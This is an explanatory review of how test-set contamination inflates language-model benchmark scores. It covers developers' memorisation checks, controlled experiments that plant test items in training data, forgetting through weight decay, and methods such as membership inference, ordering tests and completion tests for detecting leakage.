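The results are still good evidence that copied fixes account for only a small part of the lead. Anthropic's conclusion that memorisation "does not explain" the improvements is reasonable if it means most of the improvement. But the filter would probably miss cases where a model had memorised which file to change, or what the hidden tests required, but wrote different code.

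### Rewritten questions and omitted benchmarks

Anthropic found that its training data contained most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. It had filtered out the images but missed much of the text. With so many leaked items, a clean subset would have been of little use, so Anthropic rewrote 100 questions by hand, changing the question or the chart so that the correct answer was different but about as hard to find. For example, a question about the second-highest line in a chart might become one about the second-lowest.

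Mythos Preview and two rival models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro, all scored higher on the rewritten questions. *Section 6*, an online summary of the card, gives Mythos Preview's scores as 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the new versions. A model that had relied on memorised answers should have done worse, so a large effect is unlikely. But with 100 questions, each score has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so the test could easily miss inflation of a few points. The rewritten questions also mostly concern familiar charts, so a model that remembered what a chart showed could benefit on both versions.

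Anthropic could not do the same for MMMU-Pro, which tests university-level questions with images. It found a large fraction of the benchmark's images in its training data, mainly from textbooks and homework sites, and few of the questions were easy to rewrite at the same difficulty, so it left the benchmark out. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 had included MMMU-Pro results.

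BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, needed another approach because some answers had leaked online in places that Anthropic could not easily identify. Mythos Preview answered 24.0% of the questions correctly when Anthropic ran it without web access or its usual reasoning stage. Some responses contained long deductions, so Anthropic also considered only the short ones, of which 15.1% were correct. Anthropic regards that figure as the better upper bound on memorisation.

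The effect on the main score is probably much smaller than 15 points, since a model with web access would have found most of those answers anyway. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with its search tools. If it had memorised 15.1% of the answers and got them all right, it must have solved about 84.6% of the other questions. If the memorised questions were as hard as the others, memorisation raised the score by 2.3 points. That is less than its 3.2-point lead over Opus 4.6, which may have memorised some answers too.

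### Later system cards

Reports on later models contain less evidence of this kind. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro and added in a footnote that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 held after removing problems with signs of memorisation. *incomparable swe bench pro scores*, a blog post about the announcement, objects that Anthropic did not identify those problems or give the score without them. It also notes that OpenAI raised the issue when it released GPT-5.5 but did not disclose whether GPT-5.5 itself showed signs of memorisation.

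Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) and for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) give new SWE-bench scores but refer readers to the Mythos Preview card for the memorisation check. That card explains the method, but it can't show how much the later models memorised, because they had different training data and produced different answers. Without the number of flagged problems and the filtered scores, readers cannot judge whether Mythos 5's 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified is inflated.

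Anthropic became more cautious in describing SWE-bench Pro. In the April and May cards, it wrote that the benchmark had "no public ground-truth leakage", meaning that its reference solutions had not leaked publicly, although the April card also reported signs of memorisation on it. In June, Anthropic changed "no" to "reduced".

By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had no separate section on contamination and now discussed it under individual benchmarks. It gave no score for SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had criticised for similar reasons, but still reported 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro. For ArXivMath, which draws mathematics problems from recent research papers, Anthropic had tested Mythos 5 on problems from March and April to avoid overlap with the training data. It tested Mythos 5.1 on problems from June 2026, the month of its knowledge cutoff.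 Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% without tools, but Anthropic had not checked whether any of the source papers were in the training data and wrote that it could not rule out contamination.

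## Experiments that plant test items in training data

The clean-subset check compares items that happened to leak with items that did not, and the two groups may differ in difficulty. Researchers can avoid this problem by picking some of a test's items at random, adding copies of them to the training data and training a model on the result. Because the choice is random, the planted and unplanted items are equally hard on average, so any gap in accuracy too large to be chance must come from the exposure. In the inflation formula *c* × (*m* − *a*), the accuracy on planted items is *m* and the accuracy on the others is a fair estimate of *a*.

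### Keeping the unseen items unseen

The design that takes the least compute trains one model with some test items planted in its training data, then compares its accuracy on those items with its accuracy on the unplanted ones. This works only if training on one item doesn't help with another. Otherwise accuracy also rises on the unplanted items, and the gap understates the effect of planting.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained each model twice, once on a clean corpus and once on the same corpus with planted text. On ELLie, a test of sentences with omitted words, the clean model scored near zero, but the other scored above 50% even on items the researchers had not planted. Many ELLie items share their first sentence, so planting one item also planted part of others. Without the clean model for comparison, the small gap between planted and unplanted items would have suggested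 that exposure had only a weak effect.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, searched seven multiple-choice tests for near-duplicate questions before training and found some in every test. PIQA, for example, has two questions about how to close a cabinet, with the answers "push the door shut" and "shut the door". Their filter removed 29,756 of the 33,410 questions in SIQA. To check that the filter had worked, they compared a clean model with one that answered over 97% of its planted questions correctly. On 10,000 questions that neither model had seen, the contaminated model scored 42.2% and the clean one 41.9%.

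A solution that takes more compute is to train a separate model for each number of copies and plant the whole test each time. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, and the compute required limited them to models of at most 344 million parameters.

The compute required also affects whether researchers pretrain a model from scratch or continue training an existing one. Pretraining more closely resembles an accidental leak from the web, and the researchers know everything in the corpus. But Wei and colleagues needed about 200,000 GPU-hours to pretrain models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. Continuing from an existing model takes less compute, but the exposure is then recent and concentrated, and the model may already have seen the test. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) continued training GPT-2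 Large and treats its results as lower bounds because of this possible earlier exposure. It also trained models on other examples of the same task, to separate the effect of practice from that of seeing the test. Spiesberger and colleagues also started from existing models, which they fine-tuned on semantic duplicates.

### Memorising an answer and using it

Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, ran what they believe was the first controlled experiment on this question. They pretrained BERT, a model that learns to fill in masked words, on Wikipedia text mixed with copies of a sentiment test and its labels. They then measured how much better the model filled in the labels of planted test items than those of unplanted ones, and called this gap memorisation. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on the task and measured the gap in test accuracy between planted and unplanted items,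 which they called exploitation.

With 200 copies in a corpus of 60 million tokens, the memorisation gap was 60 points and the exploitation gap almost 40. With 100 copies in 600 million tokens, the memorisation gap was still 15 points but the exploitation gap was less than one, so the model had stored some of the labels but made little use of them in the test.

The format of the planted text can have a similar effect. Wei and colleagues planted items from WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, either as sentences with the blank filled in or as multiple-choice questions. When they planted an item as a multiple-choice question and tested it in the fill-in format, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. Olmo 3's developers may have seen the same effect on GSM8K, where removing leaked problems raised the score.

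Leaked test items usually raise scores more when they include the answer. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) pretrained small GPT-2 models on corpora with no test material, with only the text of test items, or with the text, the test prompt and the answer. On SQuAD, a reading test, the models' average F1 scores were 9.1, 9.8 and 11.5 respectively. On a summarisation test, the scores for overlap with the reference summary were 24.8, 26.8 and 28.8.

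Jiang and colleagues' other two tests are not very informative, because the models could barely do them. All the MMLU scores were about 23%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The best score on the sentiment test SST-2 was 54.9%, below the 55.8% that a program would have scored by always answering "positive". The same weakness makes their results on repetition hard to trust. They found that scores on three of the tests peaked at around 10 copies and then declined, sometimes to below the clean model's level. Later experiments with larger models and far more copies found no such decline.

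### Model size, copies and corpus size

Bordt and colleagues varied all three. They pretrained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters and planted different groups of questions 4, 12, 36 (also given as 32 in the paper) or 144 times. They measured corpus size against the Chinchilla rule, a widely used 2022 guideline of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from models trained on exactly the recommended amount.

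| Parameters | Unseen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Larger models gained more from the same exposure. When every model trained on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies added 5 points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. Training on more data reduced the gain. For the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount, but at 15 times that amount the researchers could no longer detect a gain.

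The larger models in the table were also trained on more text. The largest model's corpus was about 13 times the size of the smallest's, so four copies made up about one-thirteenth as much of it. They still added 15.6 points, compared with 5.9 for the smallest model. Diluting the copies in a larger corpus therefore doesn't protect a test if the model grows at the same rate.

A single copy of 10,000 questions makes up about 0.003% of the 774-million-parameter model's training data. Bordt and colleagues estimate from the four-copy result that one copy could add as much as 3 points. In preliminary runs, they had found gains of one or two points, which was within their margin of error. Wei and colleagues found clearer evidence in models trained on 100 billion tokens, where one copy raised accuracy on HellaSwag, PIQA and the factual-knowledge test PopQA. The same number of copies had less effect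 in models trained on 500 billion tokens, and more effect in models with 8 billion parameters than in those with 1 billion.

Kocyigit and colleagues report a similar pattern for machine translation, according to Schaeffer and colleagues' review of earlier work. Kocyigit's team planted sentences with their translations in the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Scores rose more for the larger model and for languages with little training data.

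### How models forget test items

To find out why extra data weakened the effect, Bordt and colleagues planted questions during only one stretch of a 124-million-parameter model's long training run. The stretch lasted 2.5 billion tokens, the Chinchilla-optimal amount for a model of that size. After another 2.5 billion tokens of ordinary text, the model still did better on planted questions, however many times they had been planted. After 12.5 billion, the difference in accuracy had disappeared, even for questions planted 144 times.

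How much the model forgot the planted questions depended on whether later training used new text. When the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens after planting, the model's advantage on the planted questions shrank but then levelled off above zero.

They repeated the experiment with OLMo-7B, an older relative of Olmo 3. They took a partly trained version and added four copies of every question in HellaSwag, WinoGrande, PIQA and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, to its training data. Accuracy rose by an average of 17 points. They then continued the original pretraining for 25,000 steps, 13% of the remaining steps, and the model lost 87% of that gain. The remaining difference was no longer statistically significant on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy, and was about 2 points on HellaSwag and PIQA.

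That run shows how a model forgets a leak that happens only once. Copies on the web are more likely to turn up throughout training. If 12 copies fall at random points in a run, the last one comes on average 92% of the way through, so the model has little time to forget it. In Bordt and colleagues' other runs, copies spread evenly through training had a stronger effect than copies concentrated near the beginning or the end.

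Wei and colleagues tested timing more directly by confining all the copies to one part of training. Their 1-billion-parameter model retained nothing measurable from copies in the first quarter. It retained more from copies in the last quarter than from the same copies spread over the whole run. This differs from the previous result, but in that comparison the copies only happened to fall late on average, whereas here all of them fell in the last quarter.

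Magar and Schwartz found almost the opposite. Copies in the first third of training produced an exploitation gap of up to 17 points, and copies in the last third produced none. One reason is that their learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, fell steadily during training. When they kept it constant, late copies had more effect. Their runs were also very short, which left little time for forgetting, so the newer experiments are probably a better guide to current models.

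### Using weight decay to estimate forgetting

Training a large model again just to measure forgetting is too expensive, so Bordt and colleagues looked for an estimate they could calculate from its training settings. Most developers use weight decay, which shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every step. In the common AdamW algorithm, a step works like this:

new weights = (1 − *γλ*) × old weights − *γ* × update

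Here *γ* is the learning rate, *λ* is the weight-decay setting, and the update depends on the current training text. Every later step multiplies the contribution of an earlier update by another factor of 1 − *γλ*. After *T* steps with an average learning rate of *γ̄*, about e^(−*λγ̄T*) of that contribution is left. It falls below a fraction *ε* once

*T* ≥ ln(1/*ε*) / (*λγ̄*)

With *λ* = 0.1 and *γ̄* = 0.0003, for example, an update shrinks to 1% of its original size after about 154,000 steps.

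The researchers then trained the contaminated 124-million-parameter model further with four different weight-decay settings. Stronger weight decay made it forget the planted questions faster. In all four runs, the advantage on those questions faded faster than the formula predicted the updates themselves would fade. The researchers therefore treat the formula as an upper limit on how much of an example's effect survives.

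This limit is a rule of thumb, because an early example can influence later updates even after its own contribution has shrunk to nothing. Models also forget without weight decay.

By this estimate, OLMo-7B had forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end of training. Llama 3 405B had forgotten the first 10%, if Meta used a weight decay of 0.1. The estimate doesn't show whether Llama 3 forgot the other 90%. It is least informative about data seen near the end of a run, when few steps remain and the learning rate is usually low.

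### Written solutions

Most tests in the experiments so far were multiple choice. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems that require a written solution. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on the Chinchilla amount of text, including 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set. The copies replaced ordinary web text, so the total amount of training stayed the same.

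With up to 10 replicas, the models solved almost no problems, like the clean models. At around 100 replicas, accuracy jumped to near its maximum. One replica contains about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 of them made up 2% of the training data for the largest model and 21% for the smallest, which is more of one test than could plausibly enter a corpus by accident.

The researchers then tested the models on two altered versions of each problem, one reworded with the same numbers and answer, and one with the same wording but different numbers. Accuracy fell to between 0 and 0.04%, or at most two problems in 5,000. The models had memorised each solution as a response to the exact text of its problem, and failed even when only the wording changed.

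Contamination may still teach a model something more general. The clean models were too weak to solve competition problems, so the test was unlikely to detect a small improvement in skill. In the fine-tuning experiments on MuSR, by contrast, larger models improved on unseen stories too. But Wei and colleagues also found little transfer in pretraining. Models trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions still failed to answer the originals.

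### The loss from one replica

Accuracy stayed flat at low contamination, but the models' loss on the reference solutions did not. Loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens, which is the logarithm of perplexity. For each number of replicas *R*, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the formula

loss = *E*(*R*) + *C*₀(*R*) × *C*^(−*α*(*R*))

where *C* is the amount of computation used in training. *E* is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. The fitted value of *E* was 3.594 for clean models and 0.0347 for models trained with 316 replicas. Nearly all the models trained with even one replica had a loss below 3.594. According to the fit, then, one replica lowered the loss more than unlimited training on the clean corpus could.

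The fit is less reliable than the measured losses. Its estimated floor, a loss of 3.594, corresponds to a perplexity of 36. Current models solve many such problems unaided, so they must predict the solutions far better than that. The floor was extrapolated from five small models trained on general web text and is probably not a real limit. The experiment does show that a single replica had a measurable effect on the loss.

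A model can have a much lower loss and still not produce a correct solution. Suppose its loss is 0.1 on each of the 200 tokens in a memorised solution. If it samples tokens according to their probabilities, its chance of reproducing the whole solution is e⁻²⁰, or about 2 in a billion. With a loss of 0.01 per token the chance is 14%, and with 0.001 it is 82%. Accuracy can therefore stay near zero while the loss falls steadily, then rise suddenly. In a multiple-choice test, the correct option only has to become more probable than the others, so a much smaller change can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

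### Temperature and length

Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it samples according to the probabilities it has computed. Schaeffer and colleagues found that accuracy was stable up to a temperature of about 0.56. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained with 10 or fewer replicas, but cut the scores of those trained with 1,000 by a factor of up to 40.

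Raising the temperature reduced accuracy more on longer solutions. For the largest model with 316 replicas, raising it to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and eliminated almost all correct answers on solutions of about 400 tokens.

The researchers explain these results with a second formula. In most of their models, the loss at the *t*-th token of a solution was close to

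*E* + *A* × *t*^(−*α*)

so later tokens were easier to predict, because more of the memorised text had already appeared. Here *E*, *A* and *α* are fitted separately for each model. Adding up the losses gives the chance of reproducing the whole solution, and three cases follow:

- If *E* is clearly above zero, every extra token carries a roughly constant risk of error, and the chance falls exponentially with length.
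- If *E* is close to zero and *α* is at most 1, the chance falls more slowly but still approaches zero.
- If *E* is close to zero and *α* is above 1, the risk shrinks so quickly that the chance levels off. The model can then recite solutions of any length with some fixed probability.

Sampling temperature can move a model from one case to another. If the probability of a wrong token falls as *t*^(−*α*), sampling at temperature *τ* makes it fall roughly as *t*^(−*α*/*τ*), so a low temperature makes a weak memory behave like a stronger one.

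Schaeffer and colleagues call high-temperature sampling a "truth serum" for contamination. That goes further than their evidence, because their clean models could hardly solve anything. A larger model that solves problems by reasoning might also do worse at a high temperature, and the experiment can't show by how much.

Later fine-tuning on MATH's training split lowered the test loss of models trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set, but raised it for those trained on more. Loss on problems with altered numbers nevertheless fell for most of the tuned models. They had apparently become better at new problems while forgetting the memorised ones. A developer who saw only the ordinary test score might wrongly conclude that the tuning had failed.

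### The same item with and without exposure

Even with random assignment, planted and unplanted items are different questions. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026; not the Singh behind ConTAM) instead compares two scores on the same item. The experiment splits a test into halves and trains two adapters, small sets of additional weights attached to the same model, one on each half. Each item therefore has one score from an adapter that trained on it and another from an adapter that did not.

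The experiment used 2,048 groups of tasks in Python or the database language SQL. Each task had a meaningless key and four possible values, and nothing in the task indicated which value belonged to the key. The adapter was trained on the correct pairing 64 times, in two formats. A model without that information could only guess, so its expected score was 25%.

| Model | Tasks | Without exposure | With exposure | Gain |
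| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 points |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 points |

The pairing gives strong evidence that exposure caused these gains, but their size has little meaning outside the experiment. Singh ran the adapters at 28–44% of their full strength and used a temperature of 1.8 for Gemma's SQL tasks, compared with 0.7 elsewhere. Other settings would probably have produced different gains. Singh also trained each adapter only once, so the reported margins of error don't include variation between runs.

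The tasks are also artificial. They look like programming problems, but the model only has to recall which value goes with a key. On a real test, it might work out an answer it had not memorised or combine a vague memory with reasoning. The gains persisted when Singh reworded the tasks or renamed their data fields, but the key stayed the same in every version, which made the tasks much easier to recognise than a reworded mathematics problem.

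### Comparing the doses

Four copies of a question can add 15 points, yet 10 copies of a mathematics test can add nothing, and a model can forget a question after seeing it 144 times. *The Contamination Paradox*, a 2025 workshop paper led by Schaeffer, explains such differences by the model's capacity, which depends on its number of parameters, and its incentive to memorise the test. The incentive is how much memorising the test would reduce the training loss, which depends on the test's share of the corpus.

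That share, or dose, varies enormously between experiments:

| Training data | Planted material | Share of tokens | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15.5 billion tokens, 774 million parameters | 10,000 multiple-choice questions, once | 0.003% | Up to 3 points (estimate) |
| 6.9 billion tokens, 344 million parameters | MATH, once | 0.02% | Lower loss, no clear gain in accuracy |
| The same | MATH, 10 times | 0.2% | Still no clear gain in accuracy |
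| The same | MATH, 100 times | 2% | Accuracy near its maximum |

Dose alone doesn't explain the results in the table, since the smallest dose may have raised accuracy while one 70 times larger did not. The type of answer also matters. Bordt and colleagues' 350-million-parameter model and Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model were almost the same size and trained on similar amounts of the same kind of web text. Four copies of a multiple-choice question raised the first model's accuracy by 11 points and 12 copies raised it by 25, but 10 copies of MATH left the second model's accuracy near zero. The two teams used different architectures and training settings, but a difference this large fits the explanation that reproducing a whole solution is much harder than choosing one option.

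### What small models say about frontier models

The largest models in these pretraining experiments had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and most had far fewer. Frontier models have many more parameters, which makes them better at memorising, but they also train on much more text, so each copy of a test item is a smaller share of the data. One replica of MATH would be about 0.00001% of a 15-trillion-token corpus. It would take about 2,200 replicas to match the share that one replica made up in the training data of Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model. A much larger model would probably need fewer for the same effect, but nobody has run the experiment to find out how many.

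The finding that extra data can erase contamination applies best to small models trained on very large corpora. Llama 3 70B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times its Chinchilla amount. A similar corpus is only about twice the Chinchilla amount for Llama 3 405B. At that ratio, 12 copies of each leaked question still added 18 points for Bordt and colleagues' smallest model. Their results therefore do not support the general claim that large models forget leaked questions.

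There is also evidence from released models against relying on a model to forget test items it was trained on. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base could recite nearly all of HumanEval's problems and solutions, so either it had not forgotten them or they appeared again late in its training.

Exposure to test items late in training is the most important case that these pretraining experiments leave unresolved. Developers now add carefully selected data near the end of pretraining and often train on post-training datasets several times. A test item in that data can make up a much larger share of the training than it would in a web crawl, and the model sees little new text afterward. The fine-tuning experiments, which resemble this situation more closely, produced large gains.

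Frontier models also start out more capable, so they have less room to improve on tests they can already mostly solve. The small models had to recite a complete solution to get a MATH problem right, but a more capable model might need to remember only the final answer or the key idea from a leaked solution and work out the rest.

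## Checking for leakage when the training data is secret

Few developers of leading models publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of leakage in a model's behaviour. Ravaut and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. White-box access gives researchers the model's weights, and grey-box access lets them read the probabilities it assigns to tokens. With black-box access, which is all that most commercial services offer, they see only the text it generates.

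### Likelihood scores

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest method uses perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the text higher probability. Training raises the probability of the training text, so an unusually low perplexity suggests that the text was in the training data. But a plain sentence has low perplexity even when it is new. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing the model's perplexity with that of a second model, or with how much an ordinary compression program shrinks the text.

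Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a score that looks only at the most surprising tokens. They reasoned that a new text usually contains a few words the model did not expect, while a text from the training data contains fewer. Their score, Min-K% Prob, is

score = (1 / *E*) × Σ ln *p*(token | preceding tokens)

where the sum covers only the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and *E* is the number of those tokens. Shi and colleagues set *k* to 20. Suppose two texts of ten tokens each have an average log-probability of −1, and so the same perplexity of 2.7. In the first text, every token has a log-probability of −1. In the second, eight tokens have −0.5 and two have −3. The first text scores −1 and the second −3, so the method considers the first more likely to be training data.

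To test the score, Shi and colleagues collected 394 Wikipedia pages about events from 2023 onwards, which the models could not have seen, and 394 pages from before 2017, which they probably had. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72 and perplexity 0.67.

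They also planted items from four tests in 27 million tokens of web text and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the mixture. Min-K% Prob separated planted items from unplanted ones with an average AUC of 0.86, only slightly better than perplexity at 0.84. But the model's exposure to the planted items was recent and strong. When the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth, the AUC for BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, fell from 0.91 to 0.64.

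*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% Prob tends to flag unseen text as training data when it is written in common words. This is a serious weakness for checking benchmarks, because many test questions are short and plainly worded.

### Why membership inference often fails

Pythia models are useful for checking methods of detecting training data because their training corpus, the Pile, is public and has an official held-out split. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five scores on these models, including perplexity and Min-K% Prob. For the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters, the AUC on the Pile as a whole was between 0.51 and 0.56. Source code was the only category where any score had an AUC above 0.6.

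Detecting whether a text was in the training data is difficult partly because a large model usually sees each text about once, which leaves little trace. When Duan and colleagues tested models that had gone through the same data several times, detection improved with each additional pass.

"Unseen" text is rarely all new. In the held-out Wikipedia texts, an average of 32.5% of the 7-grams also occurred somewhere in the training data. Keeping only held-out texts with an overlap of at most 20% raised the AUC of perplexity from 0.52 to 0.67. The model and the scoring method were the same, so the improvement came entirely from choosing unseen texts that looked less like the training data.

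Differences in date can also make a test for leakage look more accurate than it is. When Duan and colleagues replaced the held-out Wikipedia texts with articles written from August 2023 onwards, the AUC of Min-K% Prob rose from 0.52 to 0.72. New articles mention new people and events, so a score can separate them from old articles whether or not the model has read the old ones. The Wikipedia test that Shi and colleagues built has this problem, though Duan and colleagues couldn't reproduce its exact setup and don't claim that dates explain the whole result. An auditor who compares an old benchmark with a recent one could likewise mistake a difference in dates for leakage.

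The scores are also sensitive to small changes. When Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in training texts with similar ones, two of the scores flagged these altered copies less often than texts the model had never seen.

Later work has improved on these results only modestly. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used a much stronger method that requires training many comparison models on similar data. It worked on models of up to 1 billion parameters, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. An outsider who doesn't know the training data would also struggle to train suitable comparison models. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), Min-K% Prob had an average AUC over five open models of 0.56 to 0.62, depending on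 the length of the text, and 0.53 to 0.58 on paraphrases.

A weak signal may still be useful when there are many texts. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue that membership inference works on language models only when it tests many documents together. If the scores of seen and unseen items follow normal distributions of equal width, an AUC of 0.55 means that their averages differ by only about 0.18 standard deviations. With 1,000 items of each kind, that difference is about four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. But pooling also magnifies the effect of any other difference between the two sets, such as their dates. The method therefore needs many items that the model has certainly not seen and that otherwise resemble the suspected ones.

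### The ordering test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) tests for leakage without unseen items, by comparing the probability a model gives to a benchmark's items in their original order with the probability it gives to shuffled versions. The original order is usually arbitrary, so a model should not consistently give it a higher probability unless the model was trained on the file and learned which item follows which.

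The auditor joins the items in their published order and records the log-probability that the model gives to the whole text. The auditor then does the same for *m* random orders and calculates

*p* = (number of shuffled orders with a higher log-probability + 1) / (*m* + 1)

Suppose the published order has a log-probability of −812 and nine shuffled orders have −811, −814, −815, −816, −817, −818, −819, −820 and −823. One shuffled order scores higher than the published order, so *p* = (1 + 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.2. If the model has not seen the file, the published order is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, so it comes first or second 20% of the time. This result is therefore no evidence of leakage.

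With nine shuffles, *p* can't fall below 0.1, even if the published order has a higher log-probability than every shuffle. The lowest possible value with *m* shuffles is 1/(*m* + 1), so very strong evidence requires a huge number of them. Oren and colleagues developed a second version of the test that splits the file into blocks of neighbouring items. For each block, it subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. A *t*-test then checks whether the average difference is above zero. If 50 blocks have an average difference of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 1.5/√50 = 0.21, *t* is 2.8 and *p* is about 0.003. This *p*-value is approximate, while the one from the first version is exact.

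The researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens that included different numbers of copies of ten test sets. Six of the results were:

| Planted test | Copies | *p*, whole file | *p*, blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ | 1 | 0.099 | 0.156 |
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.485 | 0.478 |
| OpenBookQA | 1 | 0.544 | 0.462 |
| MNLI | 10 | 0.009 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| TruthfulQA | 10 | 0.009 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
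| PIQA | 50 | 0.009 | below 10⁻³⁷ |

In further runs, the test missed files with only one copy in the training data, detected some with two, and became fairly reliable at about four.

Oren and colleagues then tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. Apart from MMLU, which needed special treatment, the only significant result was for Mistral on ARC-Easy, with a *p* of 0.001. The researchers advise caution about this result. If none of the four models had trained on the test data, the chance of at least one result that low in 28 independent tests would be about 3%.

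The researchers excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 files because the test flagged them in models that could not have trained on them. One of those models was trained only on biomedical papers, and the other was older than MMLU. Items in a file may be numbered or grouped by topic, and then even a model that never trained on the file assigns a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one. Benchmark builders could prevent this by shuffling their items before publication and stating that they did.

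A low *p* on a properly shuffled file is very strong evidence that the model has trained on the file or a complete copy. A high *p* is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because the test can't detect items that leaked one at a time, in a different order or in paraphrased form.

### Completing an item from its opening

A completion test needs only the model's output. The auditor gives the model the first part of a test item and checks whether it writes the rest word for word. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba that many researchers used for experiments on mathematical reasoning. The table shows the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly when given the first 60% of the text.

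| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

MATH-500 is a selection of problems from MATH, and AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions. The last two tests are newer than the Qwen2.5 models. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B were just good at guessing how problems end, it should have completed some of the new problems too. If MATH-500 problems had unusually predictable endings, Llama should have done better on them. The most plausible explanation is that the Qwen models had trained on many of the older problems.

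Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Many of its responses contained a coherent solution even though the prompt included only part of the problem. On truncated LiveMathBench problems, it gave the correct answer 2.0% of the time.

The completion rate depends on how much of each problem the model is given. With the first 80%, even Llama completed 10% of AIME 2025 problems, probably because little remained except a standard closing phrase. A completion rate therefore means little without a comparison on items that the model can't have seen.

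Reddy and Karmakar deleted a word from each MMLU question, or hid one of the wrong options, and asked six models to restore the missing text. They counted 72.5% of the questions as showing signs of memorisation. But knowing English is often enough to guess a missing word, and knowing the subject is often enough to guess a plausible wrong answer. The researchers assumed that guessing would almost never succeed and did not check this on new questions.

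### Random rewards and MATH-500

The completion results cast doubt on the idea that reinforcement learning brings out abilities a model already has, with little need for correct feedback. In the usual method, a program gives the model a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In 2025, several teams reported that Qwen2.5 models improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers, which seemed to support the idea.

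Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect. Random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but did little for Llama 3.1 8B or made it worse. Part of Qwen's apparent learning was adaptation to the standard chat format, since the base model did badly when the researchers wrapped the problems in that format and much better without it.

To find out whether memorisation explained the rest, Wu and colleagues used a program to generate new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps, which the models could not have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on 300 others, separately for problems with 5 and 10 steps. Correct rewards, which here gave partial credit for close answers, steadily improved the model until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly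 ruined the model's performance.

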